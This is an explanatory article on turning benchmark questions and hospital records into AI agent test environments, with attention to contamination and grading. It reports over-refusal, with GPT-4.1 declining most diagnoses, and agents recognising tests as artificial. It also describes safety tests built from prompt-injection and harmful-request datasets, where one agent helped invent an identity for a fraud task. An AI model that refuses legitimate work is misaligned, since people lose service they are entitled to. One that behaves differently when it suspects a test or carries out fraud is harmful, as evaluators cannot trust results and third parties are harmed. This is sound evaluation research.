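# Building agent test environments from benchmark data and the risks that follow

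## How benchmark questions become agent test environments

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A system that looks up a shop order, checks the refund policy and pays the refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the policy is not. Before giving agents access to patients or other people's money, developers test how they behave in test environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a clinic with made-up patients, a hospital record system, an office with a mailbox and a calendar, or a stock market.

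Someone has to fill a test environment with cases and decide the right result for each one, which is slow, expert work. Benchmarks, the published sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, already contain many cases with answers. MedQA, for example, takes multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams in the US, mainland China and Taiwan. A developer can build a simulated patient from one benchmark item, meaning a single question with its accepted answer. Filling a test environment from an existing source in this way is called *seeding*.

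Seeding test environments with public benchmark questions takes little effort, but the model under test may have already seen the questions. Examiners also wrote them to sort students by ability rather than to imitate everyday work.

### The parts of a test environment

A test environment has tasks, data, tools and a grader. A task gives the agent something to do, such as diagnosing a patient or deciding how to handle a payment, and has a condition for success. The data are the contents of the simulated workplace, such as charts, ledgers or emails. The agent uses tools to read and change the data, for example by ordering a blood test or freezing an account. The grader compares the result with an answer key, which lists the answers or end states that count as correct.

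A grader can be a program, a language model or a person. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, separates the record of what an agent did and wrote from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if a reservation exists in the database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a common way to check the outcome, in which a run passes if it ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target, so different sequences of actions can be correct.

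The agent must not be able to read the answer key. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a framework for building agent tests automatically, the agent starts with the request and the initial environment, while the evaluators keep the goal and the checking procedure. Similarly, the environment for the finance tasks in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) stores answer data alongside a ledger, journal entries and the results of requests, but no tool returns the answer data.

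### One exam question, taken apart

The following question is invented, in the style of a licensing exam.

> A 58-year-old woman has had constipation, tiredness and low mood for four months. She passed a kidney stone last year and takes no medicines or supplements. Her blood pressure is 138/84 and her physical examination is normal. Blood tests show calcium of 11.6 mg/dL (normal 8.5 to 10.5), phosphate of 2.2 mg/dL (normal 2.5 to 4.5) and parathyroid hormone of 96 pg/mL (normal 10 to 65). What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Cancer that has spread to bone. (B) Primary hyperparathyroidism. (C) Vitamin D poisoning. (D) Sarcoidosis.

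The accepted answer is B. An overactive parathyroid gland releases too much hormone, which raises blood calcium. In the other three conditions, high calcium normally lowers the hormone level.

To convert the question, a developer first deletes the four answer options, then sorts the remaining facts by who could know them. The woman can report her age, her symptoms, her kidney stone and that she takes no medicines, so those facts go into the patient's file. Her blood pressure and calcium have to be measured, so they go into a second file that only the examination and test tools can read. The correct answer, "primary hyperparathyroidism", goes into a third file that only the grader can read.

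*Meissa* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini model for this sorting. The prompt includes the exam question and its correct answer, and it tells Gemini not to put examination findings or test results in the patient's part, because the agent has to request them. One weakness of this design is that Gemini sees the answer while it writes the patient's story, so a careless conversion could bias the story towards that answer.

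Chen and colleagues then give the agent only three tools: one to request a physical examination, one to request a test, and one to end the run with a diagnosis. Their agent receives the patient's account at the start, whereas in *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) a second language model plays the patient, so the agent must ask questions. In a sensible run on the invented case, the agent reads about tiredness, constipation and a kidney stone, and requests routine blood tests. These show a calcium of 11.6, so it requests a parathyroid hormone test, gets a result of 96, and submits its diagnosis.

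The designer writes the grading rule last. It needs more thought than it would for a multiple-choice exam, because an agent that writes out its answer can name something related to the correct diagnosis without matching it. If the diagnosis is primary hyperparathyroidism, for example, the agent might submit "parathyroid adenoma", a benign tumour of the gland and the most common cause of the condition. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether two such names describe the same disease. The designer of the invented case would do better to decide beforehand whether to accept the adenoma.

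The exam question also omits most of what a doctor might want to know, such as kidney function, family history and X-rays. Chen and colleagues prompt the converting model to "use reasonable defaults or leave empty" when a field is missing. A default adds a fact that no examiner checked, while an empty field makes the simulated patient less realistic. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), the simulated patient answers strictly from the case description, and the developers concede that real patients rarely reply with "I don't know" over and over. The environment can also leak the diagnosis more subtly. The agent in *Meissa* gets a list of the examinations and tests available for the case, which for the invented woman could include parathyroid hormone. That would be a strong hint before the agent has ordered anything.

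An invented bank-fraud question can be divided in the same way. Three payments of $4,900 go from a retired customer's account, quiet for years, to a new payee an hour after a password reset from an unknown phone. An analyst must release the payments, block them or call the customer. In the test environment, the agent receives the alert at the start and can use tools to look up the payment history, the login log and the customer's reply to a call. Only the grader has the label "account takeover". The run passes if the three payments end up blocked in the ledger and the customer's ordinary bills still go out.

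In a companion case, the customer might really have bought a new phone and be paying a builder. The right end state might then be the same as the starting state, and an agent that did nothing would pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, ahead of one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to succeed at a test exactly when it has the ability in question, and that the grader should report success exactly when the agent has succeeded. A multiple-choice exam meets the second condition almost automatically, but once it is converted into an agent test, the grader has to be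 designed to meet it.

### What carries over and what changes

Conversion preserves the answer and the facts of the case, apart from any invented defaults. It also preserves the case mix, the proportions in which different kinds of case occur, though no single case shows it. A developer who converts 200 exam questions gets a clinic with 200 patients picked by examiners, and few of them will have tiredness that is never explained. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives a parallel from mathematics. Examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses their questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

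The conversion changes the format and the order in which information arrives. The agent has to think of ordering the hormone test, whereas the exam candidate reads the result before reaching the question. This difference can matter a good deal. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test of assistants that act in everyday scenes, made the comparison in the opposite direction. It froze 120 interactive tasks into fixed sequences of images, each with a question, and tested eight models on them. Freezing the tasks inflated the scores. Models also answered many items correctly in only one of the two forms, so freezing did more than make the tasks uniformly easier.

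Some conversions are less extensive than the clinic. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved more than 80 benchmarks into one agent format with an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. Some of these were plain question sets, such as the hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. There the developers let agents use tools, write files and run code while answering, but the questions stayed the same and the agent still sees each one in full from the start. Even this lighter kind of conversion can go wrong. Four tasks from one benchmark, GAIA2, reached the human reviewers. On all four, the adapting software never triggered the simulated events that the grader depended on, and every run timed out whatever the agent did.

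### Contamination and its three routes

The facts and the answer survive when a benchmark question is converted into an environment, so anything a model has retained about them may still help it. *Contamination* is the exposure of a model to test items or their answers before or during the test. *Memorisation* is a model's ability to reproduce specific content it was trained on. Contamination can occur without memorisation, because a model may have been trained on a question without retaining any of it.

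In its original training, a language model learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Benchmarks posted online end up in that collection, along with pages that quote them. Rewording a benchmark question offers little protection. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts an item as directly leaked if the training text contained it verbatim, partly paraphrased, translated or reformatted. By the same reasoning, splitting a question among the patient, laboratory and grader of a test environment does not make it new.

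Benchmark items can also enter a model's later training, when developers train it on worked examples or reward successful attempts. This can easily happen with environments seeded from benchmarks, because they are used for training as well as testing. Chen and colleagues converted MedQA questions partly to produce example runs for training their own model. They took the questions from the benchmark's training portion and found no eight-word sequences shared with the test questions. A developer who didn't keep the two sets separate would be testing an agent on cases it had trained on.

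Further training can also bring back the effect of earlier exposure to test questions. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained small models on 25 billion tokens (word fragments), inserting five copies of the test questions from a maths and a coding benchmark early in the run. By the end of the run, these models' advantage over clean models had almost disappeared, so a check at that point would have missed the exposure. When both groups were trained further on material free of test questions, the gap returned, in most cases at two to four percentage points.

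During a test, an agent with a web browser can search for phrases from its case and find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts such finds by severity: search results that reveal a benchmark's name or a question's number, pages that give context for the question, and pages that contain both question and answer. Angulo and colleagues also count answers left in the environment's own files as this kind of contamination. They point out that it is specific to a single run, so the same benchmark can be clean in a run without web access and contaminated in the next run with it. A simulated clinic whose only tools are examinations and medical tests at least prevents web searches.

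Prior learning can still be legitimate. A medical test ought to reward an agent for knowing what high calcium together with high parathyroid hormone means, because that is medical knowledge. But if the agent answers "hyperparathyroidism" only because a 58-year-old woman with a calcium of 11.6 matches a question in its training data, it has learned just that one item. Likewise, a bank can use a model's knowledge that a password reset followed by payments to a stranger often means theft, but not its memory that "block" is the answer to a particular published question. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the ability the score is claimed to show.

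Applying that distinction requires an experiment. If the woman's hormone level is lowered from 96 to 6, B becomes wrong, so a model that reasons from the results should change its answer, while one that recites should still choose B. The agent's behavior is less conclusive. An agent that names the disease before ordering any tests may be reciting, or it may have recognized kidney stones, constipation and low mood as typical signs of high calcium. Scores alone are even less conclusive. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax-law questions, estimated Gemini 3 Pro's contamination at about 90% and also found that it had the best accuracy when answering directly. Either a leaked test or a strong model could produce that pattern.

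The line between memorising leaked questions and gaining ability is also blurred. When Kocyigit and Yildirim used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, the models exposed to leaked questions also improved on other benchmarks of the same skills, so they had apparently gained some ability from the leak. The evidence is weaker for maths, because the comparison benchmark consists of edited versions of the leaked questions.

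### Three sources of cases

Besides reusing benchmark questions, developers build test environments from real records, such as hospital charts with the names removed, past market prices and company filings. They also use generated worlds, whose patients, firms and accounts come from rules, statistical models or language models. *ClawForge* (2026), for instance, generates tasks for a simulated office with email, a calendar and files. Developers also mix sources. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on a medical model from Google, gives results for 415 simulated patients, 215 built from MedQA questions and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records.

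Benchmark developers have long reused existing data. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review reused data from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% used language models to generate data, while fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Many combined several of these approaches.

People who favour reused questions point to their low cost and expert-checked answers. They and their critics disagree about how much of a score comes from memory, and whether breaking a question into pieces reduces that share. Real records reflect the mix of cases in actual work, but well-known collections may also have leaked, privacy rules restrict new ones, and a chart records what a doctor did, which may have been wrong. If an environment uses past markets, the model may have learned the outcomes in training. Newly generated patient cases cannot have leaked before they were created,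 but people disagree about whether they resemble real patients, and who can vouch for the answer key when a language model wrote both the case and the answer. Agents may also recognise any of these environments as a test and behave differently in it. If public questions are compromised, it remains unclear whether a developer can alter or audit them enough to keep using them.

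## The case for reusing benchmark questions

The answer key is the hardest part of a test environment to make, and a benchmark question already has one. A developer who invents a patient must find a doctor, and preferably two, to confirm the diagnosis. The case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which describe real patients and ask readers for the diagnosis, come with an answer that pathologists have confirmed. Exam questions have no such confirmation, but their writers chose the facts so that one option would be the best answer.

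Ready-made cases also save work. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues assembled 2,000 cases for CRAFT-MD, a test of how well models diagnose through conversation. They took 1,800 from MedQA and 100 from an online question bank, and only the remaining 100 were new.

The patients in exam questions are fictional, so a developer can publish the whole environment or send its contents to a commercial model without asking a hospital. Researchers who want the hospital records in MIMIC-IV have to apply for access, even though the names have been removed. Reuse also provides a baseline, because a developer can test a model on the original and converted forms of the same case and measure how much its performance drops. With a new case, someone would first have to write the exam version.

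The most interesting argument for reuse is that a converted question tests extra skills, because the agent has to find the facts itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turns 304 cases from a medical journal into step-by-step investigations. The agent reads a short abstract, then at each turn asks about the patient, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. The paper also adds up the price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit, which exposes waste that a written question cannot, such as ordering every scan available. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should grade more than final answers, and should also assess reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources. Graders can look for all of these in the record of a run in a simulated clinic.

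If the converted test measures something new, it might matter less that a model has seen the original question. AgentClinic shows to what extent this is true.

### AgentClinic

Schmidgall and colleagues built 215 of AgentClinic's cases from a random sample of MedQA's diagnostic questions. GPT-4 sorted the contents of each question into a structured file that follows the template of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, a practical exam in which medical students question and examine people playing patients. The researchers then checked every case by hand.

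Four language models then simulate the clinic, with the facts divided among them much as in the invented calcium case. The model under test plays the doctor and gets only an objective. A second model plays the patient, a measurement model reports findings and test results on request, and a moderator grades the diagnosis. The doctor has 20 interactions with the patient and the measurement model before it must give a diagnosis. The researchers used the same method to build 200 cases from MIMIC-IV records and made another 120 cases with images from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s challenges.

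The October 2024 version of the paper tested seven models that newer ones have since overtaken. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, solving 62.1% of the MedQA cases and 42.9% of the hospital-record cases. GPT-4 solved 51.6% and 34.0%. Llama 2 scored lowest on the MedQA cases, at 4.5%. GPT-4o is newer than both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 but solved only 34.2% of the MedQA cases, slightly fewer than GPT-3.5. Scores on the original MedQA questions were "only weakly predictive" of scores in the simulated clinic. Schmidgall and colleagues note that licensing-exam results are also poor predictors of how well young doctors perform in hospital.

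The journal version, published in April 2026, keeps those scores and adds results for four models trained for medicine and three human physicians. The best of the four models scored 58.3% on the MedQA cases, and the physicians averaged 54%. The physicians' margin of error, 28.5 points either way, is too wide to tell whether doctors do better or worse than any of the better models.

The journal version also reports a manual check of how much GPT-4 found out as the doctor. In a sample of its conversations, an average of 67% of the relevant facts in the original question came up. The average was 72% when GPT-4 got the diagnosis right and 63% when it got it wrong. This supports the claim that the clinic tests information gathering, although the nine-point gap leaves much of the difference between success and failure unexplained.

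Results also depend on the interaction limit. When the researchers cut it from 20 to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, partly because it often gave no diagnosis. Raising the limit to 30 also lowered accuracy, to 43%, and the researchers suspect that the longer transcripts were harder for the model to process. Twenty was the best of the five limits they tried for GPT-4, but another model might have done better with a different one.

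Scores on reused questions are only partly comparable with earlier scores. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, reran 214 of the MedQA cases. Meta's Llama-4 solved 51.4%, almost exactly GPT-4's earlier score, and an agent system built on Llama-4 solved 60.3%. But the rerun used GPT-4o-mini as the patient, the measurement model and the moderator, while the original had used GPT-4 for the patient and the measurements. The agent system could also search the web, and did so in nearly every case, about ten times per case. Because the cases were made from public exam questions, it may have been able to find the answers online.

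### What conversation costs in CRAFT-MD

CRAFT-MD is more useful for showing why scores fall, because Johri and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They gave models each case as a vignette, the compact written description found in exams, and as a conversation with a simulated patient who answers in everyday language. In a third version, the model received only the patient's opening description and could not ask questions. In a fourth, it received the conversation condensed into one paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed. They ran every version with and without the exam's four answer options. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows.

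| How GPT-4 received the case | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation condensed into a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

When given answer options, GPT-4 scored about 19 points lower in conversation than with a vignette. Condensing the conversation raised its score by only four points, so most of the loss was probably due to facts that never came up. Removing the options lowered its score by 33 points even when it had the whole vignette. The three other models in the comparison also did worse in conversation than with vignettes, and worse again without options.

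According to Johri and colleagues, CRAFT-MD completes 10,000 conversations in 48 to 72 hours, plus 15 or 16 hours of expert review. They estimate that human testers would need 500 hours to play the patients and experts another 650 to evaluate the results. Harvard Medical School, in its account of the work, adds that no real patient has to face an untested system. Both advantages come from simulating the patient, so an environment filled with generated cases or hospital records would share them. Reusing benchmark questions contributes the stock of 1,800 cases with answers.

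### Safety benchmarks converted by governments

Government testers have relied on reuse outside medicine because little else was available. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published an account of it in July 2025, titled *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. The part that Singapore led examined whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Its tasks came from seven public datasets and a small new set from Kenya.

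| Source | What it covers | Leakage tasks | Fraud tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests to agents | 4 | 28 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | General agent safety | 25 | 6 |
| InjecAgent | Malicious instructions hidden in what tools return | 25 | 0 |
| ToolEmu | Risky use of tools | 25 | 0 |
| BrowserART | Harmful acts in a web browser | 0 | 18 |
| AgentDojo | Attacks through hidden instructions | 0 | 13 |
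| Kenya's new tasks | Phishing and impersonation | 0 | 10 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests to chat models | 0 | 4 |

These counts add up to 158, though Seah and colleagues report 156 tasks per language. The participants translated the tasks from English into eight other languages.

Because public datasets for agent safety were scarce, the testers adapted some tasks written for chat models. They turned questions about how to do something, and requests to write instructions for it, into requests to do it. The converted tasks therefore test whether an agent will carry out a fraud, for example, rather than whether a chat model will explain one. All the tools were simulated, so mistakes could do no damage outside the test. A payment tool, for example, would return a confirmation without moving any money. Some of the source datasets had used a language model to improvise the tools' replies. The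 testers used fixed programs instead so that agents would get consistent replies in every language.

The two models tested passed about 46% and 23% of tasks on average across the languages. In an earlier exercise by the same network, which used conversational tasks, the highest pass rates were around 99%. Seah and colleagues treat the difference as only a possible sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents, because the models, topics and amounts of data had also changed.

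When a harmless task left room for an unsafe mistake, such as a message with two possible recipients, an agent failed if it leaked something, refused outright, or could not work the tools. Execution failures occurred in about 30% of harmless tasks in English, so a low pass rate does not distinguish unsafe agents from incompetent ones.

Some of the clumsiness came from the tools. A simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept the site's ordinary search syntax, which agents kept using. The samples were also small. A difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks, and each combination of model and language was run only once. Grading was another weak point, with two grading models disagreeing with human annotators at average rates of about 23% and 28%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute.

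In at least seven English runs, the agents appeared to notice that the setting was artificial. One agent was asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. It complied, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The reused data may have been what made the agents notice. According to *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), a report from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the public benchmarks contained email addresses such as bob@example.com and websites whose addresses pointed to the tester's own computer. Agents tended to assume that such scenarios were synthetic, which made it hard to infer how they would act in real ones.

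Singapore and South Korea therefore wrote their own tasks for a follow-up, which Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The two government institutes produced 12 tasks, including employee onboarding, refunds and flight booking, compared with almost 150 from reuse. They modelled the tools on widely used real software and wrote between 5 and 15 grading criteria for each task. Baek and colleagues still saw some agents behave as though they knew they were in a simulation.

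### Does interaction defeat memorisation?

In the 2026 version of their paper, Schmidgall and colleagues say they expect that converting exam questions into simulated clinic cases will reduce the risk from leaked questions, because it breaks the direct link between question and answer. For example, a model that has memorised the question about the woman with a calcium of 11.6 never sees it as a block of text in the clinic, and it learns the calcium level only if it orders the test. They concede that they "cannot entirely exclude" the risk. In the 2024 version, they relied on the weak correlation between MedQA and AgentClinic scores, which they took as evidence that leakage "may not be an issue", and they keep that argument in the 2026 version.

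Experiments with deliberately contaminated models offer some support. For *KIEval* (2024), researchers trained models on the test questions of ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, which raised their accuracy on those questions by more than 45%. When another model questioned them interactively, they did slightly worse than a model without this training. *JudgeAgent* (2025) reports a similar pattern with follow-up questions, including for MedQA.

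In both experiments, though, the interaction raises new questions that the memorised answer does not settle. AgentClinic still ends by asking for the same diagnosis as the exam question. If the doctor model recognises the case from a few details, the memorised answer is as useful as it was on the exam. GPT-4 drew out two thirds of the relevant facts in an average conversation, which may be plenty to recognise the case.

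Memory can still help a model even when its score drops. In an invented example, a model gets 85 of 100 exam questions right, 40 of which it had memorised, and then solves 52 of the same 100 cases in a clinic, a drop of 33 points. In the clinic it solves 21 of the 60 unfamiliar cases, or 35%, and 31 of the 40 memorised ones. If the two groups are equally hard, it would have solved only 14 of those 40 without memorising them, so memory adds 17 points to its clinic score.

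Scores drop for several reasons unrelated to memorization. In CRAFT-MD, most of the loss in conversation seems to come from facts that never came up, and removing the answer options lowered GPT-4's score further. The choice of model for the simulated patient also affects accuracy. In AgentClinic, GPT-4 scored 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. GPT-3.5 often just repeated the doctor's question back as a denial. Clinicians who reviewed 20 of the conversations noticed that the measurement model sometimes left out values from a test.

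The three human physicians tested in AgentClinic averaged 54%, while Schmidgall and colleagues give 87% as the human expert score on the written licensing exam. Doctors have presumably not memorised the answer key, so something other than memorisation must explain most of that gap. Three physicians are a small sample, and they are not the experts who scored 87%, but the gap is about as large as many of the drops in models' scores.

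The follow-up by Singapore and South Korea shows how much the environment alone can change a score. The two institutes tested the same three models on jointly designed scenarios, but each built its own software and simulated user. The strongest model completed 39% of its runs with no correctness or safety errors in Singapore's environment, and 8% in South Korea's. Singapore AISI attributes the difference to the set-up and the software around the model. The higher score in Singapore's environment is not evidence that the model remembered more there.

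A very low score can also mean that a model hardly attempted the task. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 1.4% of the MedQA cases, yet it did better than the other plain models on a set of hard written medical questions. They attribute the low score to its internal safety constraints. It gave no diagnosis in more than 90% of AgentClinic's image cases. Its AgentClinic score is therefore almost no evidence of what it had memorised.

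The weak correlation between MedQA and AgentClinic scores is also poor evidence against leakage. If every model has memorised a similar share of MedQA, all their scores rise by a similar amount and the correlation does not change. A model that mostly declines to diagnose, as GPT-4.1 did, would weaken the correlation further, and by the 2024 paper's reasoning that would count as evidence against leakage.

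Looking directly for memorised text is better, but finding none is hard to interpret. Johri and colleagues ran a detector over their 2,000 cases and found no overlap with GPT-4's training data. They note that the detector is usually right when it flags a case, but that its miss rate is unknown.

A proper test would vary only whether the model has seen the cases. A developer could train one copy of a model on half of the cases, then run both halves through the same environment, with the same simulated patient and the same question limit. If interaction stops the model from benefiting from memorised cases, it should score about equally on both halves. Schmidgall and colleagues plan a different check, in which they give a model a retrieval system and measure how far looking things up can replace reasoning in AgentClinic.

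*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* kept the 56 newest of its 304 cases, from 2024 and 2025, out of development, partly because many had appeared after the training cutoffs of the models being tested. Similar scores on old and new cases would suggest that memorization adds little to the scores, provided the new cases are no easier.

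## The case for real patient records, old and new

A real hospital chart may lack the facts needed to settle a question, whereas an examiner writing a test case would include them. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe such a chart in a short account of *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test in which agents investigate real hospital records. A patient with cirrhosis came in with hepatic encephalopathy, a confused state that develops when a damaged liver stops clearing toxins. The patient had stopped taking a medicine that removes those toxins, which could explain the episode. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and an infection of that fluid was the most dangerous possible trigger. Doctors check for this infection by drawing a sample of the fluid with a needle, and nobody had drawn one. The agents had to say whether the chart established the trigger, and the correct answer was that it lacked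 the data. Thirteen of the 16 agents gave a definite answer, and seven of those ruled out the infection on the basis of other tests.

People who favour real records argue that cases like this are hard to get any other way. A gap in a converted exam question is a by-product of the conversion. A gap in a chart means that nobody ordered a test, the patient refused it, or the result never reached the record, and the agent has to work out what it can still conclude. Charts are also messy. A billing code may name a disease that the doctors' notes rule out, and a scan may be listed at the time a doctor ordered it, not when it took place. Hospital records also cover whoever falls ill nearby rather than patients chosen by an examiner. In AgentClinic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 both solved fewer of the hospital-record cases than of the exam cases. This fits the argument but doesn't show what made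 the records harder.

### Turning charts into an environment

Developers first de-identify the records by removing names, addresses, exact dates and other details that could reveal who a patient is. They load the records into software that responds to requests as a hospital's system would. Clinicians then write tasks, and a program or a model checks the results.

According to *Medmarks*, the 100 patient profiles in MedAgentBench, a benchmark from a team at Stanford, come from the university's research repository and cover five years of laboratory tests, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures and medication orders. The profiles contain 785,000 records in total, according to *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI. Agents access the records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a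 standard for exchanging health data between programs. They send one kind of request to read a patient's chart and another to add an order to it. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote the 300 tasks, and an agent has at most eight rounds to finish each one.

In one task, the agent must look up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below 3.5, order a replacement dose and a blood test for 8 a.m. the next day. The dose is 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below that threshold. The agent must therefore order 30 milliequivalents and the blood test if the chart shows 3.2, but neither if it shows 4.1.

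Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the dozen models in the first trial, completed about 70% of the tasks. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues later reached 91% with GPT-4.1, mostly by redesigning the software around the model. The first agents had to write raw web requests, in which a small syntax error could make a run fail. The redesigned agent had ready-made tools for searching and ordering, a calculator, and a tool that put the final answer into the right format. Much of the original failure rate was therefore probably unrelated to medicine.

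Missing data caused a different problem. In another task, the agent must look up a patient's last HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. Some charts have no HbA1c result, so an agent could treat that like an old result and order the test, or decide that the condition is not met and do nothing. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues consider both readings reasonable, but only the first is correct under the answer key. They then gave the agent a memory to store corrective instructions after a sample of its failures, and its score rose to 98%. One of those instructions was to order the test when no result exists.

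*PhysicianBench* (2026), a later test on hospital records, points out that MedAgentBench's 300 tasks come from only 10 templates, so an instruction learned from one task fits many others. A new employee would have to learn MedAgentBench's conventions too, but the last seven points probably reflect familiarity with them more than skill at reading charts.

### Auditing old charts in CliniCARE-Bench

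*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes all its cases, including the cirrhosis patient, from MIMIC-IV, which covers 364,627 patients at a single academic medical centre. Clinicians developed 25 scenarios, each a question a hospital might ask about past care, and the researchers applied each one to 30 patients, for a total of 750 cases. The agent reads one patient's chart at a time through tools for laboratory results, notes, medications and other chart data. It can also search a collection of medical guidelines and run calculations, but it has no web access. It must answer yes or no, or say that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous.

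In one scenario, the agent has to find out whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer is yes if creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL or reaches 1.5 times the patient's baseline. With a baseline of 0.9, any value of 1.2 or more in those 48 hours is enough. If the highest of several values is 1.1, the answer is no. If the hospital measured creatinine only once and got 1.1, the peak is unknown, so the answer is that data are missing. For a patient on long-term dialysis, the thresholds do not apply, and the case is ambiguous. The agent also has to establish when the scan took place, because it may have been ordered hours earlier.

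Patient charts don't include these verdicts, so Chatrath and colleagues had three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge every case using the full rules, and took the majority verdict. The models were unanimous on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the other 11. In a sample of 75 cases, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 split ones, though they worked from the models' reports instead of searching the charts themselves. At that rate, clinicians would dispute about 46 of all the split verdicts, or 6% of the cases in the test. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the 16 systems tested.

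This is an awkward weakness in a test that appeals to realism, since the patients are real but models largely produced the answer key. Human verdicts might not have been much more consistent, however. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them.

GPT-5.5 came first, with 76.1% of verdicts correct. When the right answer was one of the two indeterminate verdicts, all 16 systems wrongly answered yes or no between 21% and 55% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, giving an indeterminate verdict when the chart settled the case, only 7% to 17% of the time.

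For each scenario, clinicians had also listed shortcuts that the agent must not take, such as inferring an outcome from a billing code alone or treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. A language model checked every run for these shortcuts. Chatrath and colleagues then recalculated the scores, counting a correct verdict only if the agent had taken none of them. Every system lost between 4.8 and 14.8 points, and the ranking changed. The table shows eight of the 16 systems.

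| System | Correct verdicts | Rank | Correct without a prohibited shortcut | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 1 | 71.3% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 2 | 70.0% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 3 | 65.6% | 4= |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 4 | 64.8% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 5 | 67.5% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 7 | 57.9% | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 9 | 65.6% | 4= |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 12 | 60.8% | 7 |

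Gemini 3.1 Pro falls five places because about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. GPT-5.5 lost the least and was also the test's main judge. Overall scores were much the same when five different models judged the runs, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.5 favoured itself. The judges disagreed about individual criteria, and the researchers class 16% of these criteria as contested.

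The case mix is less realistic than the charts. The researchers deliberately balanced likely yes, no and indeterminate cases, and they warn against reading the proportions as clinical prevalence. The mix affects the overall ranking, because 14 of the 16 systems came first or joint first on at least one scenario. A hospital that mostly audits kidney injuries could reasonably rank them differently. Real records can provide a realistic mix only if developers sample patients in their natural proportions, and common, easy cases would then fill most of the test.

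### Scans, slides and planted errors

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of hospital data. Its 75 tasks span nine categories, including CT and MRI scans, tissue slides and record databases. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 57.3% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 50.7%. Claude Opus 5, which came second in CliniCARE-Bench, passed 32.0%, so the scores in the table above may already understate what current models can do. With one attempt at each of 75 tasks, the margin of error on the top score is about 11 points either way.

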